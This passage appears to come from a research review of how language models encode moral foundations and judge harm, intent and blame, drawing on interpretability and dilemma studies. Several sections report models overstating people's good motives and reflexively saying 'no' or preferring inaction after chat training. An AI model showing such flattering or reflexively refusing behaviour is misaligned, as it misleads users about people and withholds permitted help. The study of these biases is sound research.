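Yu and colleagues found that the effects of post-training differed across model families. If chatbots emphasize harm because of their safety training, we might instead expect post-training to strengthen care relative to the other foundations in every family. Post-training strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation generally increased in the Llama and Mistral families but weakened in Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the changes were small, and 5 of the 35 changed sign when the researchers used a different measure of separation.

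In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary features matched loyalty and fairness best, while in the post-trained version they matched care and purity best. Training that made a model judge mainly by harm would not obviously strengthen purity too. But the two versions' autoencoders came from different projects and were trained on different data, which may partly explain the change.

Base models already had a direction for care, so safety training didn't create it, but it may still have made harm count for more. The distances measure only how well a model tells posts about care from other posts, and a model could learn to give cruelty more weight without getting better at recognizing it. A more direct test would compare how wrong a base model and its post-trained version rate cruel and impure acts that people find equally bad.

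### The argument for pluralism

Yu and colleagues argued for pluralism most fully in a version of the paper that covered only two post-trained models. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If morality came down to harm, a model that learned from human writing would hold all the foundations along one axis.
2. In fact each foundation has its own direction, and that direction also separates posts that people labelled.
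3. Pushing a model along one of these directions changes its answers about that foundation, so the model uses the distinction.
4. Therefore models hold morality as several dimensions that don't reduce to one another.
5. Models learned this from human language, so it supports the view that human morality is plural.

The main problem is that a harm-based morality would not have to put everything on one axis. An insurance company distinguishes fires, floods and burglaries because it needs to know what happened, but it still turns every claim into a single sum of money. A model that condemned acts only for their harm would likewise have to distinguish corpses from traitors, if only to predict the next word of a story. Schein and Gray's illustration allows 1,500 kinds of moral violation. Dyadic morality predicts one quantity behind the verdicts, which is compatible with a rich representation of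 the acts.

The researchers made the directions from stories they had already sorted by foundation, so the directions may reflect the stories' subject matter. If they had sorted the same stories by setting, they would probably have found directions for kitchens and offices. Those might well have carried over to Reddit posts about cooking and work, but that wouldn't show that settings are moral foundations. The researchers checked that the stories were similar in length and that no shared negative tone set the foundations apart from the social norms, but those checks can't rule out the influence of subject matter. Xu (2026) similarly found, in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, that classifiers trained on a model's activations depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

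*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) grouped moral sentences by the activations they produced in OLMo-2 7B, an open base model, without telling the clustering program which foundation each sentence belonged to. The groups barely matched the foundations, with agreement peaking at 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still identify each foundation almost perfectly. So the activations contain information about the foundations, but differences between foundations aren't the main way the activations vary from one moral sentence to the next.

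Some pairs of foundations are also too close together to be called "irreducible". When Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with one another instead of with non-moral posts, the distance between loyalty and authority was between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models. Purity was usually the most isolated foundation. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, its distance from authority was 0.82, while loyalty's was 0.07. Purity's isolation is the best evidence for pluralism, but it may partly reflect subject matter, because corpses and strange sex are the most distinctive topics in the vignettes.

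These distances don't support moral foundations theory in particular. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and purity stood apart from the other binding foundations, so the split between individualizing and binding concerns didn't appear. Reblitz-Richardson didn't find it either, though with only six foundations that test had almost no statistical power. By contrast, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami et al., 2025) reports a hierarchy that fits the theory in several mid-sized models. It also reports that the layers that best distinguished the foundations could be used to predict how wrong people judge acts to be. This begins to link the foundations to verdicts, but a layer can encode both the kind of act and its wrongness without the model judging the act wrong because of its kind.

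Yu and colleagues are more cautious in the appendices to the 14-model version. They write that the distances between foundations don't directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human thought, and that it is unclear how the geometry they found relates to dyadic morality. This caution seems right, and with it they withdraw much of the argument's conclusion.

### How similar the directions are

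The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are. For directions of length one, it is $v_i \cdot v_j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson gives the cosines between foundation directions for three small OLMo base models from the Allen Institute for AI, but Yu and colleagues don't give them for their own directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier for each of six foundations (including liberty) to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones that matched them in topic and structure, then used the classifier's weights as the direction.

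| Set of six directions in OLMo-2 1B | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | About 0 |
| Non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment, each against its own matched sentences | 0.01 |
| Moral foundations, each against its own matched sentences | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts, all against the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The cosine was 0.23 for care and purity, and 0.33 for loyalty and authority, the most similar pair. So the foundations have something in common that tense and sentiment lack, but each direction is mostly distinct. The bottom row shows that a common baseline can make unrelated concepts look alike. Yu and colleagues subtracted the same stories about social norms to get each foundation's direction $v_k$, so this shared baseline probably explains part of the overlap among those five directions.

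A simplified model of the 0.26 helps to show what it could mean. Suppose each direction consists of a part $s$ that all the foundations share and a part $u_k$ that is unique to foundation $k$:

$$v_k = \sqrt{0.26}\; s + \sqrt{0.74}\; u_k$$

If the unique parts are unrelated, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.26. A supporter of dyadic morality could interpret $s$ as perceived harm and $u_{\text{purity}}$ as the subject matter of corpses and chickens, while a supporter of moral foundations theory could interpret $s$ as general wrongness and $u_{\text{purity}}$ as a distinct sense of degradation. Alternatively, $s$ could be just emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having ruled out.

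The shared part, whatever it is, appears early in training. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was 0.06 before training, reached 0.34 after 5,000 steps and slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. Safety training can't explain this, because these checkpoints are from the base model.

The simplified model also shows why the missing steering scores matter. Suppose a model's verdicts depend only on $s$, and $s$ is harm. Pushing the model along the purity direction by $\alpha$ also pushes it along $s$ by about $0.51\alpha$. It would then judge impurity more harshly and pass the steering test, although purity has no separate influence on its verdicts. The same push would make it equally harsh about cruelty, which would show that the effect isn't specific to purity.

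Yu and colleagues did steer with one direction that contrasted two foundations, from authority to care. They chose a layer where steering changed the gap between the two scores, then checked the model's answers to a different questionnaire about general values. The answers shifted as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, such as toward more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition. This suggests that steering can move models toward care and away from authority, at least in their answers about values. But subtracting authority from care cancels $s$, so the experiment can't show whether both foundations depend on harm.

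All of this assumes that a foundation's direction stays much the same whichever examples it is built from, and it may not. Reblitz-Richardson built directions from two sets of examples, the new sentences and 30 of the original vignettes. In OLMo-2 7B, the two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations, all built from the new sentences, had an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction and the common baseline inflates the 0.41. Still, the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the choice of foundation.

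The two studies also differ on how purity relates to the other foundations. In OLMo-2 1B, care and purity fell in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. That interpretation fits Schein and Gray's view, but Reblitz-Richardson offered it after seeing the result, and in the models that Yu and colleagues tested, purity was mostly far from the other foundations.

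### Mixing morality with price

The part that the foundations share may not be specifically moral. Cho and colleagues found that some models give lower grammar ratings to sentences about immoral acts, and they found a similar effect on judgments of value. They added an irrelevant object to each of the same 17 actions, such as a cheap Casio or an expensive Omega watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, and asked models how valuable the object was.

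Qwen2.5 7B's answers about price correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the action and at only 0.30 with the object's real price. The answers of GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, correlated better with price (0.61) but still correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings. By contrast, neither price nor grammar had much effect on the models' own moral ratings.

Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. They suspect it arises because people use words like "good" for deeds, sentences and watches alike. The activations of base models showed the same overlap as those of post-trained models, so post-training isn't needed to produce it.

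Any overlap between care and purity has a third possible explanation, besides shared harm and shared wrongness. A model might represent cruelty and desecration as similar because both are bad in the very general sense in which an ungrammatical sentence is bad. Overlap of this kind would give little support to either theory of morality.

Value entanglement is also a reason to distrust measurements from a single layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' scores along the morality and price directions correlated positively in the early layers (up to 0.37) but negatively in layer 17 (−0.80). Measurements from layer 17 alone would have suggested that the model associates good deeds with low prices.

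To find out whether the overlap affected the ratings, Cho and colleagues removed the morality direction while the model was answering. The general formula is

$$h' = h - \beta\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the component of the activations along $v$. This had unreliable effects, so the researchers used $\beta = 2$, which reverses that component. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change.

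Moral considerations had been interfering with the model's other judgments, and the researchers could reduce this without disabling the model. The same technique could show whether judgments of purity depend on harm.

### Removing harm to see whether purity survives

None of these studies removed a harm direction and then asked the model how wrong impure acts are. In the closest experiment, which was preliminary, Reblitz-Richardson removed one foundation's direction at a time from OLMo-2 7B. This mainly disturbed how the model continued text about that foundation. The result gives some support to separate representations, but the experiment did not compare these effects with those of removing random directions, and a change in how the model continues text does not show that its moral judgments changed.

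Removing the care direction would not be enough, because care is not the same as harm, and most of the care direction could just be the subject matter of the care stories. The care and purity directions have a cosine of 0.23, so removing the care direction would leave about $1 - 0.23^2 \approx 95\%$ of the purity direction (measured by squared length). Condemnation of impurity would therefore probably survive even in a model that condemned everything for its harm.

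To find a direction for harm itself, the researcher would need to average over pairs of stories that differ in harm but share a topic. These could include the soup stories with and without the roommate's illness, and betrayals that do and don't get someone killed. Some pairs should involve harm that people accept, such as painful and painless versions of the same operation. Otherwise the direction would capture wrongness, and removing it would weaken every moral judgment whether or not models judge by harm alone.

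A supporter of dyadic morality might object that pain in an operating theater isn't harm in the relevant sense, which requires an agent who intends damage. The objection is fair, but a direction built only from malicious injuries would be very hard to separate from wrongness. The best compromise is probably to build one direction from malicious injuries alone and another that includes pain like that of surgery, then check whether they give the same result.

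The researcher would then remove the direction and collect wrongness and harm ratings in separate conversations. Invented ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show how the results might look.

| | Wrongness of cruelty | Wrongness of desecration | Harm of desecration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| After, if harm drives both verdicts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After, if purity also counts in its own right | 2 | 4 | 1 |
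| After, if the removal missed much of the harm | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The harm ratings in the last column are needed to check that the removal worked. A network may store the same information along several directions, so a verdict that survives the removal of one direction may still depend on harm. If the model still rates desecration 3 for harm, the removal has failed, and the model's continued condemnation is little evidence that it judges by anything else. Another check would be to train a new classifier on the altered activations. If the removal worked, the classifier should not be able to tell harmful stories from harmless ones.

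If both kinds of condemnation collapsed, the researcher would have to check that the cause was the loss of the model's representation of harm. Removing random directions should not have the same effect, and neither should removing a direction for things that are unpleasant but not harmful, such as ugly buildings or badly written sentences. If removing the direction for unpleasantness weakened condemnation just as much, the model would be relying on general badness, as we would expect from value entanglement.

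If a model still rated desecration 4 for wrongness and 1 for harm, that would be strong evidence against the representation claim for that model. The experiment needs only an open model and a few hundred stories, so researchers could run it on a base model and its post-trained version. If the base model still condemned impurity after the removal of harm but the post-trained one did not, that would be much better evidence that safety training teaches models to judge by harm than any of the distances measured so far.

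## Whether models judge by the roles of agent and patient

Removing the concept of harm from a network would show whether a model's verdicts depend on it, but dyadic morality is also about who does the harm (the agent) and who suffers it (the patient). A judge that uses Schein and Gray's template should treat direct, intentional injury as worse than injury that someone merely allows. It should also read intent into bad outcomes, see agents as less able to suffer, and imagine a victim when a wrong seems to have none. A judge that added up harm and preferred the smaller total would have no reason to do any of this.

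Moral foundations theory also allows intention and directness to matter when someone is cruel, so most tests of these predictions can't distinguish between the two theories. The tests can show whether models respond to the roles of agent and patient or only to the amount of damage.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten models, with between 4 and 26 billion parameters, 90 dilemmas in which every option has a moral cost. They compared each model's choices with four rankings of moral rules. Two mainly call for minimizing total harm, to humans first, then animals, then robots. The other two put avoiding direct personal harm above minimizing total harm. When the models had no instructions about which rules to follow, all except Llama 3.1 8B made choices closest to one of the rankings that put avoiding direct harm first.

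That headline result is weaker than it looks. A model's score for a ranking is a weighted average of how well it satisfies each rule:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a ranking puts a ban on direct harm first and minimizing the total second, and the first rule counts twice as much as the second. If neither option in a dilemma involves direct harm, a model that chooses at random always satisfies the ban and minimizes the total half the time, so it scores $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5)/3 \approx 0.83$. Under a ranking that contains only the rule about totals, the same choices score 0.5. Singh and colleagues warn that scores for different rankings aren't comparable, partly because safety training makes some rankings easier to satisfy.

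Better evidence comes from four dilemmas in which one person's death would save five. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a runaway trolley in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge, nine of the ten mostly did nothing, even when told to minimize the number of people harmed. The models were also very reluctant to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or to kill a healthy person for his organs.

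A harm-minimizing judge would treat these four cases alike. The dyadic template fits the models' choices better, because a man who pushes another man to his death is much more clearly an agent harming a patient than someone who pulls a lever. *A moral Turing test* reports that versions of GPT-3.5 already distinguished between personal and impersonal harm.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models accept the general principle of harming some people for a greater good, using a questionnaire that measures agreement from 1 to 7. One item states that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Ordinary people averaged 3.31. Of the 11 models that answered consistently enough to score, nine scored significantly lower, including GPT-4 at 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.53. Many of the models also agreed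 more than people did that we should help others impartially, even when this requires personal sacrifice. So they seem to favor increasing total well-being but object to harming someone to do it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their agreement with a principle doesn't show that they would apply it.

Models' judgments also depend on who suffers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. By default, 19 of the models tended to keep the rule. Sauter and Schirmer then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, vividly described the suffering it would relieve ("terrified screams"), or replaced the strangers at risk with someone close, such as family. Each change made most models more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

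A judge that counted only harm should not care whether the hostages are strangers or relatives. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits. In a small survey of 132 people, rule-breaking rose by 12 points when the hostages were family, by 11 when their suffering was described vividly, and by only 8 when the benefits were stated. People therefore seem to have been influenced more by who the victim was than by the consequences, unlike most models.

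### Safety training and the preference for doing nothing

Safety training could produce the same reluctance to push. Developers reward models for not endorsing violence, and "I push the man" looks much more like a forbidden answer than "I pull the lever". Singh and colleagues favor this explanation. It is partly compatible with dyadic morality, since the people who rate models' answers may also judge by the template. But if it is right, the models' choices reflect a policy about what to write, which may not match how they judge someone else's act.

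One way to separate the two would be to ask a model how wrong it was for a man to push someone off the bridge. The psychological theories are about judgments of this kind, while *CORDA* makes the model choose what to do. Some of the models' failures to follow instructions were also unrelated to avoiding harm. Command-R 7B was instructed to put humans before robots, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots and wrote that this "prioritises human life".

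*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a more general preference for inaction. According to PsyPost, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, endorsed inaction more often than 285 Americans did across 13 dilemmas, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Dyadic morality does not explain this preference well, because it gives a judge no reason to avoid actions that harm nobody.

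The same models also had a bias toward answering "no", like the one Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This bias can look like a preference for inaction. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a model may say "no" both when asked if it would leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked if it would stay on the call.

Asking a model both whether to act and whether to refrain separates a bias toward inaction from a bias toward "no". Suppose a model says "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to act and 60% of the time when asked whether to refrain. It chooses to act in 20% of cases under the first wording and 60% under the second, an average of 40%. So it has a mild preference for inaction and a stronger one for "no", which it says 70% of the time. Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in a similar way and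 found that both biases remained.

None of this explains the different answers to the lever and footbridge cases, because a model that always preferred inaction, or the option containing the word "not", would not have pulled the lever.

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that chatbot training produces the general preference for inaction. The contrast between the footbridge and lever dilemmas might have a different origin, so it would be worth running both dilemmas on the same three versions.

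### Reading intent into bad outcomes

The first studies of how models treat intention tested systems that are now obsolete. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. MoCa (Nie and colleagues, 2023) found less than 50% agreement between models, including GPT-4, and people about whether acts were permissible, and found that the models weighed the relevant factors differently from people. Almeida and colleagues ran experiments from moral and legal psychology on several models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites that work as evidence that models' answers vary less than people's and exaggerate the majority view.

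More recent evidence suggests that models sometimes attend to physical causes where people attend to minds. *Actual or counterfactual?* asked ten models to divide responsibility between collaborators on a task. People assign responsibility according to how hard each collaborator tried or could have tried, but the models mostly went by how much force each one exerted. The difference appeared only when the collaborators failed. Effort is closer to intention than force is, though it isn't the same thing.

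The best-studied prediction concerns a profit-minded chief executive whose program harms or helps the environment as a side effect. In Joshua Knobe's original experiment, as described in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. When *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the same story, the model assigned the maximum blame for the harm in every run and the maximum praise for the help in 99.2% of runs. Because the answers varied so little, the planned statistical analysis was unusable.

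Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a much larger test, with 80 stories in which someone knows his action will have a side effect and doesn't care. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies. Models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally each person caused the side effect.

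| Judge | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B, post-trained | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

All the post-trained models attributed more intention to bad side effects, as dyadic morality predicts. The human figures are only a rough guide, because they come from 22 people who read 20 of the stories.

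Raimondi and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the asymmetry, but it may only reveal one that the base models already had. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and a model that ignored the story and gave a middling rating would also show almost no difference between good and bad side effects. Researchers could settle this by checking whether the base models gave higher ratings to people who plainly meant to cause the outcome. The same worry applies to the base version of Llama in the research on inaction.

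They also traced the asymmetry to particular layers. Replacing a post-trained model's activations at one well-chosen layer with the base model's removed the asymmetry almost entirely. Because this replacement discards everything the post-trained model had computed up to that point, it shows that the asymmetry depends on that earlier processing, but not that a single layer contains it.

We can't learn from these stories whether harm in particular makes a side effect seem intentional, because the bad outcomes are bad in almost every way. Suppose instead that the chief executive's program causes a company to print the national flag on toilet paper, and he knows this and doesn't care. If models also called that intentional while rating it harmless, the effect would come from wrongness in general.

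### When models don't suspect malice

All the models in that research are small and fairly old. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested current models and found that they can attribute less intention to harm than people do. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened, and either stays silent or reports it. People suspect to some extent that a doctor who reports wants to hurt or embarrass the colleague. Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, attributed this motive to the doctor less than people did.

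The difference was clearer in free text. When people read a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of their explanations mentioned a wish to harm or get back at his colleagues, depending on what he did. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its explanations. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, that figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair instead hardly changed it.

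Gemma may have detected malice but learned in post-training not to report it. To check, Wu and Shi trained classifiers to detect each motive from Gemma's activations. They put this internal signal and the written rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. When the doctor reported within the clinic, the signal for wanting to harm the colleague was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02. That difference could easily be chance, so there was little sign that the ratings concealed malice. For duty, however, the signal was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, which suggests that Gemma's ratings exaggerated the doctor's good motives.

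This shows that models don't rate an act as malicious just because it hurts someone. It doesn't refute the prediction about inferred intent, because the colleague is a fraudster and most readers would regard reporting him as a good outcome. The finding also means that intention ratings may need correcting before they are used in a formula like Varshney's, since a model may rate people's intentions too highly when it judges them favorably.

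### Blaming driverless cars

Chu and colleagues compared models' judgments of human and machine drivers who cause identical accidents. In one scenario, a vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. They wrote this scenario for the study so that the models couldn't have read it before. GPT-4 rated the human driver's blame at 3.80 out of 10 and the automated system's at 6.72. People also blamed the machine more, but the gap was smaller, with 5.24 for the human driver and 6.73 for the automated system.

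It isn't clear that GPT-4 was blaming the machine, because the question covered the driving system and its manufacturer together. Varshney argues that people who can't punish a machine look for a human to hold responsible, and GPT-4 may have done something similar by blaming the company.

Another experiment asked about the car alone, in four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. On scales from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as 0.08 more harmful, 0.08 less morally right and 0.08 less intentional than the human driver's identical action. In an earlier study by Hidalgo and colleagues, Americans also rated the car's action as more harmful and less right, but they rated it as more intentional, a pattern that fits dyadic morality well.

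GPT-4's ratings don't fit the product of harm and intention well. If it rated the human driver's action 0.6 for harm and 0.2 for intention, the product would be 0.12. Adding 0.08 to harm and subtracting 0.08 from intention for the car gives $0.68 \times 0.12 \approx 0.08$, so the car's action should seem less wrong, not more. The product could rise only if GPT-4 had rated the accident as more intentional than harmful, but it regarded neither driver's action as intentional.

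GPT-4 may have been repeating a stock answer. It explained that driverless cars follow algorithms and have no intentions or consciousness, and chatbots have often learned to say the same about themselves. The data are also from 2023, so the experiment needs repeating with current models, preferably asking what the car was trying to do instead of whether it acted "intentionally".

### Victims who share the blame

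Typecasting implies that someone who seems responsible for his own misfortune will also seem less of a victim. Hosseini and colleagues tested something close to this with 12 models, some of them with reasoning both on and off. In their scenarios, two people need the only available kidney, and only one of them has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs.

Models and people held such a person responsible for his behavior to almost the same degree, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the person with healthier habits, while models mostly chose to decide at random. Models chose that person in only 9.4% of cases with reasoning on and 24.7% with reasoning off. They also rated deciding by past behavior as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

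People's choices fit typecasting, but they also fit the simpler idea that people should bear the consequences of their own decisions. The models' choices suggest that seeing someone as an agent doesn't stop the models from protecting him. When reasoning models rated the drinker highly responsible but still chose at random, they usually acknowledged his responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

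That still doesn't test typecasting, which is about how much someone seems able to suffer. A model could judge the drinker less sensitive to pain and still toss a coin because it follows a rule about fairness. GPT-5's willingness to help with taboo acts that it condemns also shows that a model's decisions can differ from its judgments.

What the drinker knew affected the models' judgments more than it affected people's. The models judged him much less responsible if he had no way of learning about the risk. They treated being misinformed about the same as having no information, whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI. This is consistent with judging by whether the agent understands what he is doing, although medical ethics, with its emphasis on informed consent, teaches the same thing.

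*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* found no traditional victim blaming in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 across 144 scenarios. The models tended to assign responsibility according to who had followed the rules. When they were asked how to prevent the accident, 89.5% of their suggestions were about the wider system, such as the road or the law, so whether they focused on who was at fault depended partly on how the question was worded.

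The victim's gender also affects models' judgments. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), researchers changed the gender of people in accounts of everyday conflicts. Four models were less likely to blame the narrator if she was a woman, and much more likely to blame the narrator if the other person was a woman. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by between 2.7 (Qwen-32B) and 9.2 (GPT-5 mini). If a model would otherwise blame the narrator 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises that to 70%.

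Dyadic morality could explain both effects if models treat women as more vulnerable and less capable of doing harm. The models may instead have learned to respond strongly to the mistreatment of women, without judging how much women suffer. Ratings of each person's vulnerability would help distinguish these explanations.

Models don't always divide a conflict into a culprit and a victim. In van Nuenen's study of everyday dilemmas, rewriting a story sometimes led the models to agree on a verdict. In 41% of those cases, they agreed that everyone was at fault, and in only 9% that the narrator alone was. A model that strictly cast one party as the agent and the other as the patient should find it difficult to see both as wrongdoers, though that is often the right verdict in a petty quarrel.

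### How to test typecasting

Nobody seems to have tested typecasting or completion directly in a language model. A test of typecasting could copy the human experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), where people read about a human or chatbot assistant that did something immoral or morally neutral. They attributed less moral patiency, roughly the standing of someone others can wrong, to an assistant that had acted immorally. The drop was larger for the human than for the chatbot.

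A version for models should include heroes as well as villains. Typecasting predicts that both will seem less sensitive to pain, because both are agents. But a lower rating for a villain's pain could also be spillover of the kind that Cho and colleagues found in grammar ratings, or it could reflect a judgment that he deserves to suffer. The researcher could describe a man named Daniel in one of four ways, then ask how much it would hurt him to burn his hand.

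| What the model reads about Daniel | Pain rating if the model typecasts | Pain rating if badness spills over |
|---|---|---|
| He waited for a bus | Baseline | Baseline |
| He robbed three strangers | Lower | Lower |
| He rescued three strangers | Lower | Same or higher |
| Three strangers robbed him | Higher | Same |

The stories should not mention that Daniel is strong or brave, since either might be a good reason to expect him to tolerate pain. The experiment should also be run in reverse, varying how much Daniel has suffered and asking the models how much blame he deserves for a later theft. Varshney suggests measuring the strength of typecasting as the rate at which perceived agency changes with perceived vulnerability. Testing several levels of suffering would let us estimate that rate for each model, and a rate near zero would count against typecasting.

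### How to test completion

The obvious test of completion is to describe a harmless taboo act and ask who was harmed. For example, a family might make a lampshade from their late grandmother's skin at her request. In a matching story, they could make it from her old raincoat. The question should offer "nobody" as an answer, because "Who was harmed?" alone encourages the model to find someone. In separate conversations, the researcher would ask the model how wrong the act was and have it describe what happened next, to see whether it introduces a victim unprompted. Wu and Shi's free-text results suggest that models may mention much less than they would endorse on a rating scale.

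The researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a victim. If a model answers that the lampshade violates the grandmother's dignity, a supporter of dyadic morality will interpret this as a judgment that she was harmed, and a supporter of moral foundations theory as a judgment that she was degraded. A reasonable rule would be to count a victim only if the answer also includes a statement that she or someone else is worse off as a result.

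If a model consistently condemned the skin lampshade but named no more victims for it than for the raincoat, that would be evidence against both completion and the coverage claim. If it named more victims for the lampshade, the result would be harder to interpret, because the condemnation might have come first and led the model to name them.

To test whether a model infers harm from wrongness, a researcher could adapt Rottman and colleagues' experiment with children. The researcher would tell the model in one conversation that an invented act is "just wrong" and in another that it is just unfashionable, and ask each time whether the act hurts anyone. Because the act is unfamiliar, the model would have no independent reason to think it does. If its answers indicated more harm when the act was called wrong, being told of the wrongness would have been enough for the model to infer a victim.

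A model that completes the template should also supply an agent when none is mentioned. To test this, the researcher could describe one village whose harvest fails and another whose harvest is unusually good, without giving a cause, and ask whether anyone was responsible. The model should name someone more often for the failure. All of these tests would work on base models if the researcher turned the questions into sentences to finish, such as "The person this hurt most was", and compared the probabilities of "nobody" and of particular victims.
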